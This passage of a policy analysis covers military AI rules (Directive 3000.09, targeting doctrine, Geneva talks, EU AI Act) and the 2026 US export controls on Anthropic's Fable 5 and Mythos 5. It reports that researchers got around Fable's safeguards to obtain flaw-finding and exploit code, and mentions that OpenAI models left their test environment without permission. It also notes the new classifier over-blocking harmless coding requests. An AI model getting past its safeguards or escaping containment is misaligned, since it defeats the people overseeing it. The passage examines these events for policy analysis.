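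Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the changes mainly affect who handles the paperwork. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems and a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent lists no change to the 10-day target or the treatment of sensors.

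Neither version relaxes the law. According to the Pentagon's announcement, the original memo doesn't authorise violations of law or change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations. The memo applies only to counter-drone equipment, so it doesn't determine whether the targeting tool or the cyber agent needs a review, or set a deadline for one.

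## Rules on autonomous weapons and what they leave out

In a weapons review, lawyers decide whether a military can lawfully use a system. Rules on autonomous weapons are narrower and limit how much a weapon may do without a person. Governments wrote these rules with missiles, drones and gun turrets in mind, so they fit the targeting tool and the military cyber agent poorly.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the directive doesn't bind the CIA, and no equivalent policy covers the whole US government.

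### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as one that can select and engage targets alone once activated. A weapon that an operator can stop still counts as autonomous if it can attack without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

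Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specific the operator's choice of target is. If an operator fires a missile at a particular column of six tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself to a tank, because the operator has selected a specific group. If the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model in a valley, the missile is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target.

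The classification also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, even if its software can do more. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the military has fielded some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can act autonomously. Commanders must get any approval the directive requires before using such a weapon autonomously. But if switching to autonomous use only takes a change of settings, the rule relies on someone noticing the change and asking for approval.

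### "Appropriate" human judgment

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The standard doesn't require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms. People can exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of sea is free of civilian ships, then sends a drone to destroy any missile boats it finds there in the next 40 minutes. She could meet the standard without ever seeing the boat the drone hits.

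If a ferry enters the area after ten minutes, her judgment is out of date. The directive partly deals with this by requiring a weapon to stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and to break off the attack or request input from an operator if it can't. These limits wouldn't save the ferry if the drone mistook it for a missile boat inside the permitted area.

Many campaigners want the stricter-sounding "meaningful human control" instead, but "meaningful" is nearly as vague as "appropriate" unless the rule also specifies what the person must know and how much time they must have. Without those details, it is unclear whether an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has meaningful control or only some control.

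### Senior review and testing

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research under secretary joins them for the first decision and the acquisition under secretary for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

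A weapon that has already passed needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Some weapons need no senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and target only equipment
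- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The *Defense Primer* describes senior review as covering semi-autonomous weapons as well, but the directive's text exempts them.

Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify as supervised defence of a base. A missile attack comes with too little warning for an operator to approve every shot, but that wouldn't prevent officials from reviewing the weapon years earlier. Supervised defensive weapons can still be dangerous, as when Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

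The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) knew of no system that had gone through the review by 2019. That could mean the military had built few such weapons, that most of them qualified for an exemption, or that it kept the reviews secret.

The testing duties are broader, because they also apply to weapons exempt from senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. Operators need training and controls that make clear which actions are theirs and which the weapon will take itself. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and the directive leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

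Much of this depends on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which sets testing standards and directs some of the retesting after a weapon enters service. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Why the directive misses the cyber agent and the targeting tool

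The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", with no exception for code that causes physical damage. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also highlighted this exclusion. The directive therefore does not cover the military cyber agent, regardless of what the agent does to the enemy's radar relay.

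This is odd, because the directive does cover other non-kinetic force. If an armed drone selected the relay and disabled it with microwaves, the directive would require realistic testing and a design that allows for human judgment. It requires neither if the agent shuts the relay down through the network, even though the radar data stops in both cases. The agent's commander still has to follow the laws of war and any separate rules on cyber operations.

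The directive is less clear about decision support. It excludes anything that isn't a weapon system, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator. It therefore covers software that highlights an approaching aircraft on a missile launcher's screen. The targeting tool does a similar job for warehouses, but it runs on the staff's computers and controls no weapon, so the directive probably doesn't cover it.

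The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which covers a weapon and the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. An aircrew can bomb a warehouse without a ranked list, so the tool doesn't seem to count as part of a weapon system. This is less clear if the tool also sends the strike order and coordinates to the aircraft.

### The April revision of targeting doctrine

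In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to a new chapter on the future, humans initiate actions now, but later there will be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

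Suppose the targeting tool could send an armed drone to strike the warehouse unless an officer stopped it within two minutes. This would be a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. Together, the tool and the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though the officer could stop the strike, because they would select and engage targets without further human input.

The officer would also struggle to use that power well. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, a strike would start roughly every four minutes. If checking a target properly takes half an hour, about seven checks would have to run at once, and none would finish within the two minutes.

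The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The claim is about present practice, so it can be true even if the Pentagon is preparing for something different.

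### The June memorandum and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum leaves open whether the Pentagon should change the human judgment standard or extend the directive to decision support.

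The deadline fell on about 3 September, and by early December there was no public report of an update. The 2023 text is the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force, because the Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the changes sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon is in a hurry to use more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

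The memorandum also orders a policy, also due within 90 days, on governing AI in national security systems, with requirements for implementation and reporting. This part has received less notice, but it could matter more to the targeting tool and the cyber agent because it isn't limited to weapons and so could cover both. How much it would restrict them depends on what officials write.

### What Congress has enacted

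Congress has passed laws that require the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but don't limit what it may build. Under the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to give notice of any waiver of the directive within 30 days. Each notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA's database of AI laws.

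These laws could alert Congress to a weaker directive, but they don't prevent the Pentagon from adopting one. They also share the directive's gaps. The directive doesn't apply to the cyber agent, so the agent's commander needs no waiver and has none to report.

The defence bills for 2027 would go further. According to Liang, the Senate committee's version would write the human judgment standard and the existing review process into law. It would require that people be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon but extend the directive to decision support.

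Neither version was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate hadn't taken up either bill. Both expire if Congress doesn't enact a compromise before 3 January 2027. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested that at least the provisions on the new command were still unsettled.

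### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017.

The group's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. The Pentagon's definition is similar, and neither covers a tool that identifies a target but leaves the attack to people. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that international forums had no agreed definition.

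The talks have centred on a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The usual candidates for a ban are weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war, for example because nobody can predict or limit their effects. Other weapons would remain legal under conditions, such as limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate. A gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles would be an obvious candidate for regulation.

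The experts were asked to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding its legal form. They adopted these elements in September 2026, but the elements are not binding until states turn them into an instrument and accept it.

The treaty's Review Conference advanced that decision only by agreeing a new mandate. It ended early on 21 November by giving the experts two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to A News. They may recommend a binding protocol, but they don't have to. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open.

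The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states hadn't agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty at once. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The ban on targeting people would go further than the laws of war, because a drone that accurately attacked only enemy soldiers might comply with those laws and still be banned.

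In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for a negotiated instrument on autonomous weapons. Russia, however, has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough.

The United States doesn't support a ban either. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting could help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. It has promoted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The accuracy argument is plausible for some weapons, but it supports testing them more than leaving them unregulated, because tests could show whether a particular weapon harms fewer civilians.

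The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few states can block a binding text. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. Supporters may therefore have to choose between a weak text that the major military powers accept and a strong one that those powers ignore.

### The EU AI Act and the February summit

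The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover the military cyber agent or a targeting tool built only for armed forces. If a police force later adopted the targeting tool for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. It also applies to a civilian hospital's agent in the EU, although the Act's strictest duties are mainly for uses classed as high-risk.

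In February 2026, 35 of about 80 states at a summit in Spain signed a text on the responsible use of military AI. Its scope extends beyond weapons that select and attack targets, which makes it much better suited to decision support. But the text isn't legally binding, and neither the United States nor China signed.

### Where the three examples fall

The table assumes that American forces use the two military systems, except in the rows on the EU and the summit.

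| Rule | Hospital alert agent | Targeting tool | Military cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Outside | Probably outside if it stands alone, covered if it is part of a weapon system | Expressly excluded |
| April targeting doctrine | Outside | Covered, but as guidance to staff | Unclear from the published account |
| US reporting laws | Outside | Outside while the directive doesn't cover it | Outside |
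| Geneva working definition | Outside | Outside while people decide on and carry out the attack | Probably outside, because it uses no conventional weapon |
| EU AI Act | Covered if the hospital is in the EU | Excluded if its use is only military | Excluded if its use is only military |
| February summit text | Outside | Covered in states that signed, but not binding | Probably covered in states that signed, but not binding |

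Weapons rules sensibly don't cover the hospital's agent. Leaving out the targeting tool is as hard to defend here as it is in weapons reviews. The rules also miss the cyber agent, which may choose most of its own steps inside an enemy network.

### Extending the weapons rules

One way to close the gap is to apply existing weapons rules to decision support and cyber operations. The House committee's bill would do this for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who calls this a "big change". Clark points out that human planners bring many kinds of expertise and check one another, while the reasoning behind an AI's plan is almost impossible to follow.

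Many of the directive's duties suit the targeting tool. Testers could feed it decoys and outdated records to see whether it still proposes the warehouse. Staff would need training in its weaknesses and a screen that shows clearly what the tool has and hasn't checked. If the tool also had to meet the conditions for fielding an autonomous weapon, someone would have to monitor changes in its data. That duty is relevant to the school in Minab, but it wouldn't have been enough alone if commanders did override warnings about old records.

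Extending the directive might also add less bureaucracy than its opponents fear. The targeting tool points out and ranks targets but leaves the choice to an operator, so it resembles a semi-autonomous weapon. If Congress only removed the exclusion for systems that aren't weapons, the tool would probably have to meet the testing and training requirements but could skip senior review. Supporters would also gain less than they might expect, because the three senior officials wouldn't review a tool like Maven unless Congress changed the exemption from senior review too.

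"Materially influence" is too broad, however, because it could cover weather forecasts and fuel schedules. A better rule would cover only software that proposes or ranks targets, matches weapons to them, or estimates civilian harm. Retired general Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that Congress won't loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Reviewing the rules every year would help, and the June memorandum already requires an annual review of the directive.

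The directive fits the cyber agent less well. Testers can't rehearse on the enemy's real network, and a copy may lack the machine that causes a problem. A geographic limit does little to confine the agent when traffic to a relay ten kilometres away passes through servers in three countries. Even if the cyber exclusion were removed, the agent might still avoid senior review, because it could qualify for the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. That exemption makes sense for a device that stops a truck, but it is risky for an agent that could disrupt a hospital on the same network without using anything its commander would call lethal force.

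### Writing separate rules

Congress or the Pentagon could instead write rules for particular uses of AI, as a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June would do. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines "high-consequence" military AI to include intelligence support for lethal targeting, time-sensitive decision support and cyber operations, as well as autonomous weapons. The definition depends on the defense secretary designating a use as presenting heightened risk, so an unwilling secretary might try to keep the list short.

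Separate rules can address how each system is likely to fail. A rule for the targeting tool could require an independent second source for every fixed target and a record of what the reviewing officer opened. A rule for the cyber agent could require a list of permitted systems, a ban on code that spreads by itself, and a time limit. The directive's requirement to stop or ask an operator is also worth adopting, so that the agent would have to wait for its commander if its route to the relay led through an unlisted machine. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, since OpenAI's models left their test environment in July without permission.

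But every new category creates another boundary to argue about. A supplier could call a product decision support to get lighter rules, then connect it to a drone a year later. Definitions can also leave gaps by accident. A bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Congress defines "use of force" as applying kinetic force, which would exclude an agent that only shuts down a relay.

The two military systems need different rules. The targeting tool should come under the directive's testing and training duties, because these already suit it and a supplier couldn't then avoid them by calling the product advisory. It would still need a separate rule on second sources, which the directive lacks. The cyber agent needs its own rules, because many of the directive's limits were written for weapons that move through physical space. If either system becomes able to select targets and attack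 them with a conventional weapon, the rules for autonomous weapons should also apply to it, even if only a setting was changed.

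## Export controls on cyber-capable models

Export controls limit who else may have a system, whereas rules on autonomous weapons limit what a military does with its own. Export controls can also affect people with no connection to a military. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two commercial AI models. A hospital that ran its alert agent on either model would have lost the agent on a Friday evening without warning.

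### How export controls work

Many countries keep two lists of controlled items. A munitions list covers items designed for military use, such as missiles and the software that guides them. A dual-use list covers civilian items that a military could also use, such as some machine tools, thermal cameras and encryption products. In the United States, the State Department runs the munitions list, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use list.

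Munitions need an export licence for almost every destination. Whether a dual-use item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Exporters of dual-use items apply to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

These lists are separate from weapons reviews. A contractor that sold the targeting tool to an ally would probably need a munitions licence, even if the ally's lawyers decided that the tool didn't need an Article 36 review.

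BIS can also privately notify a company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a wider rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

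Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The term "foreign person" covers people on temporary work visas but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents. If an Indian engineer on such a visa reads controlled source code at a hospital in Chicago, the law treats the hospital as having sent the code to India.

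### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Governments had already tried to control hacking tools through export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, which each member puts into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list.

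The list defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. It controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

That definition covers spyware, but it also covers an exploit that a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. Explaining how the exploit works could therefore count as sharing technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 Commerce proposed a version of the rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Security researchers objected that they might need government permission to report a flaw to a foreign software company, or to discuss one with a foreign colleague in the same office. A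 licence can take weeks, and the flaw remains unfixed during that time.

The rules affected security work even before the United States adopted them. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because moving exploits across the border was legally difficult. Contests like this pay researchers to report flaws to the manufacturer.

Commerce dropped its proposal after receiving more than 200 comments, and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They include a licence exception for most cybersecurity exports, with tighter limits for certain countries and government buyers. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone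 will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

The members meant the controls for spyware companies, but the controls also covered people who fix flaws, because both groups need the same techniques. No technical description could separate the two, so the exceptions depend on what someone is doing with the information. This works for an email between two researchers who know each other, but a company whose model answers millions of requests a day can't easily tell who wrote each one or why. A similar exception for AI models would therefore need some form of vetted access.

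### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

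The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so nobody had to check each analyst's nationality.

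Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the conditions of the withdrawal. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious use of the models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

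### The legal basis

Commerce acted under its dual-use rules, so the order treated the models as dual-use technology rather than weapons. Bloomberg notes that the laws Commerce cited cover civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but his description didn't change the models' legal status. Controlling them as weapons would normally have required the State Department's munitions list.

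Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second power, under the dual-use regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

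Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared such diversion. But the letter didn't explain which intelligence uses the models made possible, and it applied to every foreign person, not just to users linked to those countries. Commerce could answer that a Russian officer can open an account from Canada. That is a reasonable argument for checking customers' identities, but a weaker one for cutting off a Canadian hospital that Anthropic already knows.

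### Whether using a model is an export

When a nurse in Toronto asks Fable a question, a server sends back an answer, but she never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat her access to the model as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the weights, the outputs and access to the running model. The legal difficulty differs for each:

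| What Commerce might control | Whom this would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who receives a copy, and foreign staff who work with them | The closest fit to existing law |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce has to say which controlled item the output helps someone develop or use |
| Any access to the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

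The letter restricted access, and restrictions on access have the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. That suggests BIS lacked the power, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

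Commerce could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing because the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as a deemed export.

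The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used an exemption for software that is already widely available. This defence is difficult to reconcile with the argument about access, because if users never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed it to them.

Commerce probably went further than the existing rules allow, at least for ordinary users of a hosted model. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

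### What process Commerce owed

Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask how his department had reached its decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first.

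Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some of this at a hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place, and that Kessler said the law didn't require one because is-informed letters don't follow the same procedure as licences. That explains how BIS could act within hours. But the House members had asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology, and his reported answer doesn't settle whether Commerce could skip it.

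The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to respond. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government first contacted the company on the Friday it sent the letter. If both accounts are right, Anthropic had less than a day to examine the claim and build a fix. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

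Acting quickly can be justified when a weakness is serious, because a public consultation would tell attackers about it. But Commerce could have given Anthropic the evidence privately and set a deadline of a few days.

### The government's case and the objections

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so if Fable's safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Responding to a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler told the hearing that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call".

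Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its first statement mentioned minor flaws but not the exploit code. Its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers found. It shows that their examples were poor evidence of danger, but the same bypass could still have reached something worse. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, considers both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler named that centre when the committee asked him who assesses these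 risks, so its full findings would help settle the dispute.

Security executives objected to the precedent more than to the interruption. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared developers would remove abilities that defenders use. Katie Moussouris, who helped negotiate the 2017 Wassenaar exceptions, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts were meant for defensive work. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

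She was at least partly right. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This problem continued after the order ended, though it may since have shrunk, because Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer cyber requests than the previous version.

An export control was also a clumsy way to deal with a faulty safeguard. Criminals in the United States could have used the bypass as easily as those abroad, but the order let Americans keep using Fable. In practice, they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. The new classifier applies to all users but does little to keep foreign intelligence officers from opening accounts.

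The government also appears to have singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Some commentators suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had excluded the company earlier in the year, but nobody has published evidence of that motive.

### What the shutdown cost defenders

Nobody appears to have measured what defenders lost in those 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but this is a judgement. The executives' warnings were mostly predictions.

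Most hospitals probably lost little, because the models had been out for three days and few organisations could have come to depend on them. A hospital could also switch back to Opus 4.8 for the limited cyber work that Fable allowed. But an agent that automatically adopts the newest model might have failed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every internal tool that could call a restricted model, including through fallback settings, and work out which foreign staff could use it.

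Anthropic's partners with Mythos access had more to lose, because they were looking for unknown flaws in widely used software. Their total of at least 129,000 verified flaws covers April to July, so it can't show whether discoveries fell in late June. They probably still had access to the earlier Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two new models. Finding a flaw 18 days late matters most if an attacker finds it in the meantime. In healthcare, where patching reportedly takes 491 days on average, an 18-day delay would add less than 4% to that time.

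The approvals of 26 June went to US organisations. Foreign defenders, such as a Canadian hospital group or a German power company, had to wait until July, although neither was a plausible way for Russian military intelligence to gain access.

These drawbacks must be weighed against whatever the order prevented, and there is no public evidence that it stopped an attack. Even if the bypass had been dangerous, a control on one company's model would probably have delayed the threat only until open-weight models caught up, a matter of months.

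William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that weak controls let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones push customers towards foreign suppliers and help those suppliers catch up. He cites encryption and commercial satellites as earlier examples. A hospital in Toronto that lost access to Fable overnight might reasonably choose a model that the US government can't cut off.

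### Rules since June

By early December there was no public report of another order against an AI model. Is-informed letters are private, though, so Commerce may have sent one that nobody has disclosed.

Companies also have reason to cooperate before they receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler pointed out at the July hearing that developers who stay out of the scheme have now seen that BIS can restrict their models. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. Although the scheme is legally optional, a developer that has watched a competitor suddenly lose its best products will probably feel pressure to join.

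Commerce has also removed the only entry on the dual-use list written for AI models. The Biden administration added the entry in January 2025 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted weights that anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best downloadable model. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and a new rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

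The November rule mainly restricts remote use of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply those chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to earlier guidance that renting out computing power isn't an export. The rule could encourage Commerce to claim similar power over access to models, though it isn't a close precedent because the chips physically leave the country and Fable's weights don't.

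A developer therefore can't look up whether its next model will need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary list entry once it has worked out which abilities concern it. Like the 2025 rule, the entry could exempt models no more capable than those anyone can download. That exemption would have made Commerce compare Fable with its rivals before acting. The entry could also exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response, as Wassenaar does, and cover approved organisations together with their foreign staff, as the letter of 26 June did. Commerce would still need an emergency power for models found to be dangerous after release, but it could limit each emergency order to a few weeks unless it published its reasons.

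## When a supplier's limits conflict with military demands

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether an AI company may decide what a military does with its model. That issue is separate from export controls, which let a government decide who may use a company's model.

### Where a supplier can put a limit

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train it into the model, or keep control over updates and access.

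A contractual limit does not technically prevent the use it forbids. If the contract bans strikes without human approval, the targeting tool will still work for an officer who ignores the ban. The supplier may sue or refuse to renew, but the commander won't lose the tool in the middle of a mission.

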